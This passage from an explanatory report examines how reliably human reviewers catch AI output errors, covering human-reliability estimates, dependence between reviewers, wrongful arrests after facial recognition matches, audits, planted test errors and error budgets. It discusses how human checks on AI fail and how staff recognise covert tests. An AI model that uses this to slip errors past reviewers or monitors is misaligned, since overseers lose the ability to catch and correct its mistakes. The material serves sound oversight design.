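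These numbers are less exact than they look. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice, so if time is short only because the outputs are complex, the analyst should include time or complexity but not both. Leaving out complexity lowers the estimated miss rate to 50%. Rating the interface as misleading instead of poor raises it to 91%. An instrument that gives a wrong reading counts as misleading, and a confident but wrong AI output on the reviewer's screen arguably does too. Two careful analysts could therefore assess the same review step and reach different predictions, one of 250 escaped errors and the other of 455.

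A more serious problem is that the values come from control rooms and are untested for AI review. Whaley and colleagues expect most error probabilities for operators responding to an accident to lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, so 0.67 is far outside the range in which engineers normally use the method. The nominal miss rate of 1% seems much too low. The students in Skitka's flight task had accurate gauges and a simple job, but those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. SPAR-H also has no multiplier for how rarely the AI is wrong or how long the reviewer has known it to be right. An analyst could account for some of this under fitness for duty, which includes boredom and overconfidence, but the multiplier for degraded fitness is 5 regardless of the AI's record.

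An analyst using SPAR-H would also need to estimate the false correction rate separately, because wrongly rejecting a good output has different causes from missing a bad one.

The method is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a catch rate. Swain and Guttmann (1980) say in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which sets out THERP, that their probabilities should be good enough to compare different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant. According to the SPAR-H multipliers, putting the evidence on one screen would reduce missed errors as much as giving reviewers enough time, and either would reduce them far more than simplifying the outputs. Operators can reasonably use this ranking to decide what to try first, until they have measurements from the running service.

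### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. Swain and Guttmann call this kind of independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

THERP has five levels of dependence between two tasks. In the equations, k is the probability that the second person fails when the first person's failure has no influence. Here is what they give for 500 wrong outputs and two reviewers who each miss 20%, so that the first lets 100 through:

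| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | When k = 20% | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31% | 31 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 60 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

In these equations, low dependence cuts the second reviewer's catch rate by a twentieth, moderate dependence by a seventh, and high dependence by half, while complete dependence cuts it to zero. If dependence is high, a second reviewer who would normally catch 80% of errors catches only 40% of those the first reviewer missed.

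A second review takes the same amount of work however dependent the reviewers are. In the worked example, the first reviewer approves 9,505 outputs, and checking them again at 3 minutes each takes about 475 hours a month. That is 6 hours for each additional error caught if the reviewers are independent and 12 hours if dependence is high.

The second reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. A false correction rate of 1% adds another 94 wrong results. The total then rises from 195 after one review to 209 after two independent ones, or to 249 if dependence is high. The first review has reduced the error rate among approved outputs to about 1.05%, which is below the level at which a reviewer with these rates breaks even. The second reviewer may well spoil fewer than 94, because the first has removed the correct outputs that look most suspicious. But under high dependence, a second review reduces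 the total only if it spoils fewer than about 0.4% of correct outputs.

### Where dependence comes from

Swain and Guttmann illustrate dependence with a person who checks their own tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Dependence is low if they add from the bottom up the second time. If they wait a day, they forget the sums, and the second attempt at the arithmetic is practically independent. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because they are likely to read it the same way again.

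They also describe a taxpayer who gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses. The accountant can't detect the error, however careful the calculations, because they all depend on the record. A second reviewer who sees only the AI's own summary is in the same position.

Whaley and colleagues explain dependence as a mindset that carries over from one task to the next. Dependence is likely when a checker stands beside the operator, the two know and trust each other, and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form. Under SPAR-H, analysts should assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker of this kind and at least high dependence for a third or fourth. New information from any source can break that mindset. For AI review, this suggests hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and giving the second reviewer evidence that the first did not have.

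Reviewers' misses can also be dependent when the reviewers have no contact, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the earlier table of three kinds of error, reviewers missed 5% of the obvious ones, 30% of those that required a look at the records and 80% of the omissions. Suppose a second reviewer has the same miss rates and knows nothing of the first reviewer's decisions. About 1 obvious error, 13 or 14 errors of the second kind and 32 omissions get past both. The total is 46, more than twice the 20 expected from the average miss rate. Separating the reviewers can't solve this problem, which calls for a second reviewer who is good at noticing omissions or a checklist of what each output should contain.

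### The missing basis for the dependence values

THERP's equations move the failure probability 5%, about 15% or 50% of the way from its ordinary value to certain failure. Swain and Guttmann first tried 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped them because the step from zero to low dependence was much too big. They chose the present values to give "believable answers" for nuclear plants, called them interim, and advised analysts to use real data where available.

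Analysts have used the values unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that nobody ever documented a technical basis for them, and make a first attempt to estimate dependence from an experiment. They write the five equations as one:

second failure probability = k + a(1 − k)

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 100%. If w people fail the first task and m of those also fail the second, then m/w is the observed probability of a second failure, and

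a = (m/w − k)/(1 − k)

Yang and Park applied this to student operators starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair of steps, 5 of 15 students failed the earlier step, and 1 of those 5 also failed the later one. Yang and Park set k at 0.001, the SPAR-H value for an action, which puts a at about 20%. In their eight published examples, a ranges from about 20% to 100%, so all eight are above the value for moderate dependence.

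That is weak evidence that the old values are too low. Each example is based on one or two students who failed both steps, and in one of the examples with 100% dependence, only one student had failed the first step. Setting k, the ordinary failure rate for the later steps, at 0.1% also pushes the estimates up. That rate seems unlikely, because the students failed the earlier steps between 6% and 33% of the time. If k were 10% in the example above, a would fall from 20% to 11%. Yang and Park chose the low value because they assumed that earlier mistakes had already influenced every step in their data, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

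The experiment also covered consecutive steps by the same person, whereas a second reviewer is a different person checking the same output. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment is closer to AI review, because human testers and an automated classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Testers missed 86.4% of the commands overall and 94.8% of those that the classifier missed. With k at 86.4%, Yang and Park's formula gives a dependence of about 62%, above THERP's value for high dependence. Testers caught only six of the commands the classifier missed, so with sampling error alone, the true dependence could be from about 20% to 85%. Still, an operator who adds a human check after an automated one has no good reason to assume that the two are independent.

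It would be sensible to plan for both moderate and high dependence, which in the worked example gives 31 to 60 escaped errors. If the service can stay within its budget only with 20 escaped errors, the plan relies on reviewers being independent, which they rarely are.

### Arrests after facial recognition matches

In June 2021, security staff at a military base in Oklahoma checked the identity of Kimberlee Williams, who was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. They found warrants for her arrest in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Somebody there had impersonated bank customers in three counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars from their accounts. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

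Yu and Wessler, in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, trace how this happened. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image of the suspect to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software, which produced Williams's name and photo. Detectives compared the two photos and thought they looked alike, but did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland. The investigator told the first county's police that the name came from facial recognition. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. A single software match would have looked to them like two separate reasons for suspicion.

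Facial recognition software searches a database for faces that resemble the one in the image, and the detectives' comparison checked for the same resemblance. When the software is wrong, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like the suspect, the mistake a detective comparing two photos is least likely to notice.

A witness has the same difficulty. Police often put the matched photo in a line-up with five "filler" photos of other people, according to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation. The software chose the matched photo because it resembled the suspect, so it will probably look more like the suspect than the fillers do. A witness who picks it out confirms the resemblance but gives little evidence that it shows the same person. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, at least seven people were wrongfully arrested after such line-ups.

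Evidence unrelated to the face could have exposed many of the errors. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone other than Nijeer Parks. Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with her location in Oklahoma.

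Yu and Wessler counted 14 people whom US police were publicly known to have wrongfully arrested in this way by spring 2026. At least two later reports concern people not on their list. One is a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The other is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

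That makes at least 16 known cases, which show how two checks can fail together. We can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody has published how many searches police ran, how many false matches detectives rejected, or how many wrongful arrests never came to light.

Judges who sign arrest warrants are a third check, but they depend on what the police tell them. According to Yu and Wessler, the Maryland police did not tell the court that they had relied on facial recognition. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Osorio's case ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge saw good reason to think the court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing,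 and the ruling only allows the lawsuit against him to continue.

According to Osorio's complaint, the police department in Florence already had a policy of treating facial recognition matches only as leads. Such a policy does not specify what counts as confirmation. Detroit's policy is stricter. Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man on the list, its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. They also need evidence that the software did not help to select.

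## Measuring the catch rate in a running system

Before launch, an operator can only estimate how many errors its reviewers will catch. Once the service is running, the operator can measure this. The override rate is the easiest number to collect, but it is a poor guide to the catch rate. The table shows two services that each handle 10,000 outputs a month. In both, reviewers spoil 1% of correct outputs and override 4.95% of all outputs.

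| Monthly count | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 400 (80%) | 415 (21%) |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 95 | 80 |
| Outputs overridden | 495 | 495 |
| Wrong results after review | 195 | 1,665 |

If the operator knows the AI error rate from another source, the override rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate, because reviewers can't catch more errors than they override. With an override rate of 4.95% and an AI error rate of 20%, reviewers catch at most 25% of errors. If the AI error rate is 5%, the same override rate gives a ceiling of 99%, which is too high to be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the two rates, and adds that somebody who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. But a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, as *Just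 AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so somebody has to read a selection of the reviewed cases.

Review time has the same limits. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a ten-minute review may only mean that the reviewer left the desk. A sudden drop in review time, or an agreement rate close to 100%, is a reason to measure the catch rate.

### Auditing a sample of finished work

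In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of outputs after the reviewers have finished with them, and spends more time on each one than the reviewers had. The organisation first has to decide what counts as an error. Lijo suggests anything that the owner of the task would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. The audit should also be blind, so that the auditor doesn't know what the reviewer decided. A simple way to do this is to mix approved and rejected outputs in one pile.

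In the running example, reviewers approve 9,505 outputs a month, of which 100 are wrong. An audit of 300 approved outputs would find about three errors, which scales up to an estimate of about 95 among all the approved outputs.

To turn this into a catch rate, the operator also has to audit rejected outputs, because some of them were correct. Reviewers reject 495 a month, and an audit of 100 of these would find about 81 that were wrong. That implies about 400 caught errors, which with the 95 missed errors gives a catch rate of 400/(400 + 95), or 81%. The other 19 are false corrections, so the same audit gives the false correction rate with almost no extra work.

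The estimate of 81% is close to the truth but very uncertain. With three errors in 300 audits, the 95% confidence interval for escaped errors runs from about 20 to 275 a month, so the catch rate could be from 59% to 95%. Auditing 1,600 approved outputs would narrow the catch-rate range to about 71% to 87%. At 15 minutes each, those audits would take 400 hours, compared with the 500 hours the reviewers spend on the whole month's work. An operator can use the time better by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, such as among very fast approvals, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards.

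The auditor is a second reviewer, so dependence is a problem here too. If dependence is high, 300 audits by an auditor who normally catches 80% of errors will find one error on average instead of three. The operator would then estimate the catch rate at about 91% when it is 80%. Having auditors redo the task from the original records reduces this problem.

### When an audit finds nothing

A clean audit doesn't show that no errors escape. If a share p of approved outputs is wrong, the chance that n audits all come back clean is

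(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore puts the upper 95% confidence limit for p at 3/n after n audits without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

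If an operator audits 300 approved outputs and finds no errors, the error rate among approved outputs could still be 1%, or 95 escaped errors a month in the running example. The service in that example has a true rate of 1.05%, and about one in 24 such audits of it would find no errors. To show that fewer than one approved output in 1,000 is wrong, the operator would need to audit 3,000 outputs and find no errors. If the audit finds one error, the operator needs to check about 475 outputs instead of 300 to support the same 1% limit.

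Lijo uses the same reasoning to decide when an organisation may stop checking. In the earlier example, where checking stops being worthwhile at an AI error rate of 0.85%, the organisation would have to audit 352 AI drafts and find no errors. The drafts must all come from the same kind of task, and a new version of the model would arguably restart the count.

### Planting known errors

Audits are expensive because most approved outputs are correct. With seeded errors, the operator knows in advance which outputs are wrong, so every one of them tests the reviewer. The number needed is

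n = 1.96² × d(1 − d)/m²

where d is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. To measure a catch rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the operator needs 246 seeded errors. Reviewing them takes about 12 hours at 3 minutes each, and the result is much more precise than the one from 300 audits. A margin of 10 points takes only 62.

The result applies only to the kinds of error that the operator plants. In the previous section's example with three kinds of error, an operator who planted only obvious ones would report a catch rate of 95% for a service whose real rate is 80%. To measure the catch rate for each kind to within 5 points, the operator would need to plant 73 obvious errors, 323 that require checking the records and 246 omissions, or 642 in total. Past audits and complaints are a good source of real errors to plant, although they leave out any kind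 of error that nobody has discovered yet.

Seeding can also measure false corrections if the operator inserts outputs it knows to be correct. But if reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 seeded outputs, so auditing rejected outputs is usually less work.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have more experience with seeding than anyone who deploys AI. Their threat image projection systems add a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A security screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag's image again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise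 screeners based on their scores.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

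The projected images are useful for ranking screeners, but they overstate how much screeners catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their hit rate on projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

A test's difficulty affects the catch rate at least as much as the screener's skill does. The airport graded its covert tests by complexity. In the researchers' statistical model, an average screener looking for a gun at one type of checkpoint would catch about 82% in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex. An airport could therefore report almost any catch rate between these two by choosing its tests.

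American results look far worse. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, and the screener who patted the agent down missed a fake explosive taped to the agent's back. Fortune (2017) cites a source's estimate that screeners failed about 80% of the tests in a later round.

| Test | Share caught |
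|---|---|
| Projected images, European airport | Below 90% until the end of 2017, then higher |
| Covert tests, same airport | 79% |
| Homeland Security tests, 2015 | 4% |
| Homeland Security tests, 2017 | About 20% |

The American numbers come from leaks by officials and other sources. They also reflect more than the screeners' performance, because investigators were testing the equipment and procedures as well. A screener can't see an item that the scanner doesn't show. But a passenger with a bomb would face the whole checkpoint, so these tests are more relevant than projected images for estimating how many threats get through.

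### Staff who recognise the test

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also runs its own covert tests, and for years local airport staff carried out most of them. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, states that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. The earlier pass rates were therefore probably too high. Airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise, and some used new employees or staff from other government agencies.

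The problem continued after TSA created a headquarters team to check the local results. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) covers about 15,600 tests. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters team consistently recorded lower detection rates than local testers, and the gap exceeded TSA's tolerance. One screener explained that colleagues often knew when a test was under way because officials used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. The two teams' results agreed for checked baggage, perhaps because screeners there don't meet the person who brings the bag.

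TSA keeps the detection rates secret, so the size of the gap is unknown. It had nevertheless been reporting the higher local rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

A reviewer of AI outputs could recognise a planted error because, for instance, the customer's name is obviously invented or the case arrives at the same time each week. An operator can check for this by comparing the catch rate on planted errors with an estimate from audits. If reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors but the audit estimate is 75%, the planted errors are either recognisable as planted or too easy to catch.

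### Unrealistic errors and outdated ones

Projected images sometimes look wrong, which could also give them away. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched for threats in images from a real airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned items were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The researchers estimate that without alignment flaws, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

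That distortion is small, which suggests that obviously artificial items explain little of the gap between projected images and covert tests. The main reason may be that the projected items are easier to detect. The flaws were also much more common among loose items in trays (45%) than in bags (7%), so an airport could avoid most of them by projecting items into bags.

Seeded errors can also go out of date. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how often people notice that face recognition software has matched two different people. At the software's strictest setting, people's detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings, presumably because the only false matches left were between people who look very alike. An organisation that tightened the setting but kept testing its reviewers with old false matches would report more than twice the real catch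 rate. Seeded errors therefore need to be replaced after every significant change to the AI.

### Seeding changes what it measures

People miss more errors when errors are rare, and seeding makes errors more common. In the running example, 246 seeded errors raise the share of wrong outputs in the queue from 5% to 7.3%. If the AI were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same number of seeded errors would raise the share to 2.9%, nearly six times the natural rate. Reviewers would probably be more alert, so the operator would measure a catch rate that applies only while the seeding continues.

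*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* supports this. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that was present in 10% of trials. When the researchers scattered extra trials containing a T among the real trials, or put a block of extra trials in the middle, the students found more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggest that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback after each one.

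This is mostly good for the operator, because the measurement also improves the service. But the seeding then has to be permanent and fairly steady, since the operator can learn little from a one-month test about the month after it.

The benefit may not spread to other kinds of error either. When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Physicians who regularly see planted dosing errors may get better at spotting wrong doses but not allergies. The measured catch rate would then rise faster than the real one.

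### Testing people without telling them when

Covert testing of employees involves deception, and the case for it is strongest when the deception is small. The screeners in the European study knew the system was monitoring them with fictional items, but not which bags would contain one. An employer can do the same with reviewers of AI outputs by announcing the programme, explaining how it will use the results and keeping only the individual test items secret. The employer loses little by disclosing this much, since reviewers who know that any case might be a test have a reason to check every case.

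Using the results to punish individuals is harder to defend, partly because individual scores are rarely reliable enough. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected images are needed to compare screeners fairly, based on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of at least 0.8 is advisable when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching it took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because scores had bunched together near the top. By then, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images.

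An AI service will usually have far fewer seeded errors per reviewer. If five reviewers share 246 seeded errors in a month, each gets about 49, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. The 246 errors are enough to measure the team, but 49 are too few to rank its members. Penalties would also give reviewers a reason to warn each other about tests and to reject anything slightly suspicious, which would raise the false correction rate.

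The operator also has a duty to protect outsiders from seeded errors. If a fictional prescription reached a pharmacy, the operator would have caused a real error. A seeded error must never take effect, so the software has to intercept it even when the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, for example, the dangerous command existed only as text on the screen.

### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

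A method called capture-recapture can estimate, without planted errors, how many errors two reviewers both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Two reviewers check the same outputs without seeing each other's decisions. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If the 40 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 50:

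total errors = 40 × 30/24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different errors, so about four remain unseen. The second reviewer caught 24 of the 40 errors the first reviewer found, which gives a catch rate of 60%. With an AI error rate of 5%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 50 errors, and the second check would take 50 hours. Somebody also has to confirm that every error on either list is real, or false corrections will distort the result.

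The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, and the previous section gave many reasons to doubt that. When both reviewers find the same errors easy, their lists overlap more, and the estimated total is too low. In the earlier example of 500 errors of three kinds, two reviewers who each catch 400 would have about 346 in common, which gives an estimated total of 462. The operator would believe that both reviewers had missed 8 errors, when the real number is 46.

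The same bias appears in real data where the total is known. The formula estimates 978 dangerous commands from the catches of Anthropic's human testers and its classifier, including 35 that both missed. There were actually 1,053, including 110 that both missed.

Calculating separately for each kind of error removes the bias that comes from mixing easy and hard ones. This gives the correct total in the example with 500 errors, but the estimate for omissions would depend on only about two errors that both reviewers found. It is more cautious to treat the capture-recapture estimate as a lower limit on the number of errors. If even that estimate suggests that too many errors are escaping, the operator can be fairly confident that they are.

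### Waiting for complaints

Some errors that escape review are found without anyone looking for them, when a customer complains, an appeal succeeds or a colleague reverses a decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in their own research record, for each defect, whether a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious the defect was, and whether it was found during review, after review or in production.

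With such a record, an operator can divide the errors caught in review by all the errors anyone found. The result is usually much too high. If one in ten of the 100 escaped errors in the running example leads to a successful complaint, the operator knows of only 410 errors and calculates a catch rate of 98%.

This count includes only the errors that the people affected object to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that they may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them, so a low number of objections proves little. The lawsuits over insurance denials allege that the share who appeal can be as low as 0.2%. Errors in the customer's favour are even less likely to appear, since few people report being paid too much.

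Complaints also arrive late. If only a fifth of them arrive in the month of the error, the operator would expect two complaints about January's outputs by the end of January. If the number of escaped errors doubled, it would expect four, but four or more would also arrive by chance about one month in seven when nothing has changed.

Complaints are more useful when combined with an audit. If an audit estimates that about 100 errors escape review each month, and 10 complaints a month are upheld, then about one escaped error in ten leads to a complaint. A later rise to 20 upheld complaints a month suggests about 200 escaped errors, provided that customers are still as likely to complain. Complaints can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

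### Almost no published catch rates for AI

No organisation appears to have published a catch rate measured among its own reviewers in an AI service running in 2025 or 2026. The closest figure is Anthropic's 13.6%, which comes from paid testers in an artificial environment. Utah's prescribing pilots report agreement rates. The state could estimate the AI's errors better if physicians assessed the planned monthly samples of Legion's renewals without seeing the AI's recommendations.

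AI companies have started to disclose how much of their agents' work people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that staff review about 50 of them. These figures measure coverage, but not how many real problems staff recognise among the 50 or how many were in the records nobody opened. The paper adds that companies disclose such information voluntarily and that each uses its own measures.

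Secrecy can make even a good measurement useless. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a recent audit that used covert tests at American airports. Only 13 people were allowed to see its key finding, and none of them were in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the auditors issued their report, TSA had not given them the required response. Airports have a reason for secrecy, because a published weakness could help an attacker. That reason is much weaker for a service that summarises documents or renews prescriptions.

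*READY or Not* (2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for deployment, offers a minimum standard. An organisation must either measure the success rate of human review or state it openly as an assumption. The service in the running example would publish the assumed 80% next to its promise that 98% of results will be correct. Customers could then see that the promise fails if reviewers catch less than 79% of the AI's errors.

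## Setting the budget and acting when it is spent

A promise that 98% of results will be correct has little effect until the operator has agreed what to do when the service misses that target. Google asks teams to settle this before they start. The product managers, the developers and the engineers who run the service must all accept the target, and a written policy must state what to do when errors exceed the budget and who will do it. Most of this procedure also suits human review. The main differences are that people have to judge which results are wrong and that they learn of most errors only through audits.

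### Defining a wrong result

A good definition lets two auditors reach the same verdict on the same case. For example, "a renewal that a physician with the full record would not have issued" is easier to apply than "an inappropriate renewal." The definition must also specify whether correct results that arrive late count as errors, and whether false corrections do. Seeded errors don't count because they never take effect. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google for an online game, makes a similar exception for load tests.

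Since errors differ in seriousness, the operator needs a limit for each class. Suppose the service in the worked example renews prescriptions and may produce 200 wrong results in 30 days. It could divide them like this, with invented limits:

| Class | Example | Limit in 30 days | Action when the service exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Renewal despite a recorded allergy | 0 | Stop AI renewals of that kind and investigate at once |
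| Moderate | Wrong quantity | 60 | Send that kind of renewal to a second physician |
| Minor | Needless delay | 140 | Find the cause within two weeks |

With a separate limit for each type of error, a month with few delays doesn't leave room for a dangerous renewal. It would if the operator instead gave each error a weight, for instance 50 points for a dangerous renewal and one for a delay, and limited only the total.

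### An owner and a written policy

Google says the target should have an owner who can trade new features against reliability, usually the product manager or, in a small company, the chief technology officer. For human review, the owner needs control of both the AI and the reviewers' hours. A review team head who can't pause the AI can do little when errors exceed the budget except tell reviewers to try harder.

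Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has overspent its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate and give top priority to at least one fix for the root cause. In the worked example, 20% is 40 wrong results, so a faulty update that caused 50 wrong renewals would require an investigation even if the service ended the month within budget. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

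Thurgood also writes that the policy is not a punishment for missing the target. This matters more when reviewers' mistakes count against the budget, because reviewers who expect blame for exceeding it have a reason to hide errors.

Google recommends recording where the numbers came from, even if someone made them up. An operator that has assumed a catch rate of 80% would record it as an assumption, with a date for checking it. Google also lets a team base its first target on current performance, as long as it revises the target later. For example, a service with a measured success rate of 97.123% gets a target of 97%. That is a practical start for a mobile game, but for a service that affects people's health or income, it would make the existing level of harm the permitted one. The operator of such a service should also work out what level of harm it can justify.

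### Burn rate

Waiting until the end of the month to compare errors with the budget wastes time. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses the burn rate, which is how fast a service consumes its budget relative to the pace that would use it up exactly at the end of the period:

burn rate = observed error rate / error rate that the target allows

A budget of 200 errors in 30 days allows about 6.7 a day. At 20 errors a day, the burn rate is 3 and the budget lasts ten days.

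Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening an ordinary ticket when it uses 10% in three days. In the worked example, these thresholds are 4, 10 and 20 wrong results. The service handles only about 14 outputs an hour, and nobody knows which approved ones are wrong until an auditor checks them. The hourly alert is therefore useless here, and the three-day ticket would need a very fast audit.

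Google has the same problem with low-traffic services. If a service with a 99.9% target receives 10 requests an hour, one failure produces an hourly burn rate of 100 and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. Google's remedies include combining related services, lengthening the measurement period and generating artificial requests. In human review, seeded errors are the equivalent of artificial requests.

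### The noise in a small audit

Suppose the operator audits 200 random results, including rejected outputs, and finds four wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, which equals the budget. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the burn rate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.5.

An operator that acted whenever an audit found five or more errors would often act for no reason. A threshold of eight gives these results:

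| True error rate | Burn rate | Chance that 200 audits find eight or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 5% |
| 4% | 2 | 55% |
| 6% | 3 | 92% |

This rule reliably detects a tripling of the error rate but misses a doubling in almost half of months. The audits take 50 hours a month at 15 minutes each. Pooling three months of results gives a narrower interval for the error rate, about 1.0% to 3.5% if 12 of 600 results are wrong. However, a problem may be three months old by then.

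If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the burn rate would rise to about 1.5, but the audit would trigger the alarm in only about one month in four. A test with 246 seeded errors would show the fall clearly. The operator needs both the audit and the test, because the test can't detect new kinds of error or a change in how often the AI is wrong.

Since the evidence is often weak, the response should come in steps. Google mentions that slowing releases or rolling them back when the budget is nearly spent improves on simply stopping and starting them. For human review, an audit with unclear results could lead to a larger audit, and one with clearly bad results could lead to limits on the AI.

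### Whether a review step is worth its cost

An operator that has overspent may want to add a review step, and one with budget to spare may want to drop one. The average gain from reviewing one output is

gain = qd × cost of an escaped error − (1 − q)f × cost of a false correction − cost of one review

Suppose an escaped error costs $400, a false correction $100 and a review $5, with a false correction rate of 1%:

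| | AI wrong 5% of the time, reviewers catch 80% | AI wrong 1% of the time, reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching errors | $16.00 | $0.80 |
| Lost through false corrections | $0.95 | $0.99 |
| Cost of the review | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Gain per output | $10.05 | −$5.19 |

In the first case, review gains about $100,000 a month on 10,000 outputs. With the same costs and an 80% catch rate, review breaks even when the AI is wrong about 1.9% of the time. In the second case, review would be worthwhile only if an escaped error cost more than about $3,000.

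The result depends on whose costs the operator counts. If customers bear $300 of each $400 error and the operator counts only its own $100, the first case turns from a gain of $10.05 into a loss of $1.95. The operator would then drop a review step that does far more good than harm. The formula also requires a price for every error. A missed diagnosis or a wrongful arrest is hard to price, so a fixed limit is easier to defend for such errors.

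The same reasoning helps set the target. In Google's example, a service has $1 million in revenue and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the company should spend no more than $900 on the improvement. In the worked example, raising the target from 98% to 99% correct would prevent 100 wrong results a month, which is worth at most $40,000.

### Responses to overspending

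The standard response in software when the error budget is spent is to halt releases. This works because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort and suggests first agreeing to move some effort from new features to reliability. In an AI service, a freeze would cover new models, new instructions to the AI and new groups of customers. Going back to the old model may fix a problem that began with a new one, but a freeze won't help if reviewers have stopped looking closely.

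Suppose the catch rate in the worked example has fallen to 60%. The table compares three responses under invented but plausible assumptions:

| Response | Assumption | Wrong results a month | Budget |
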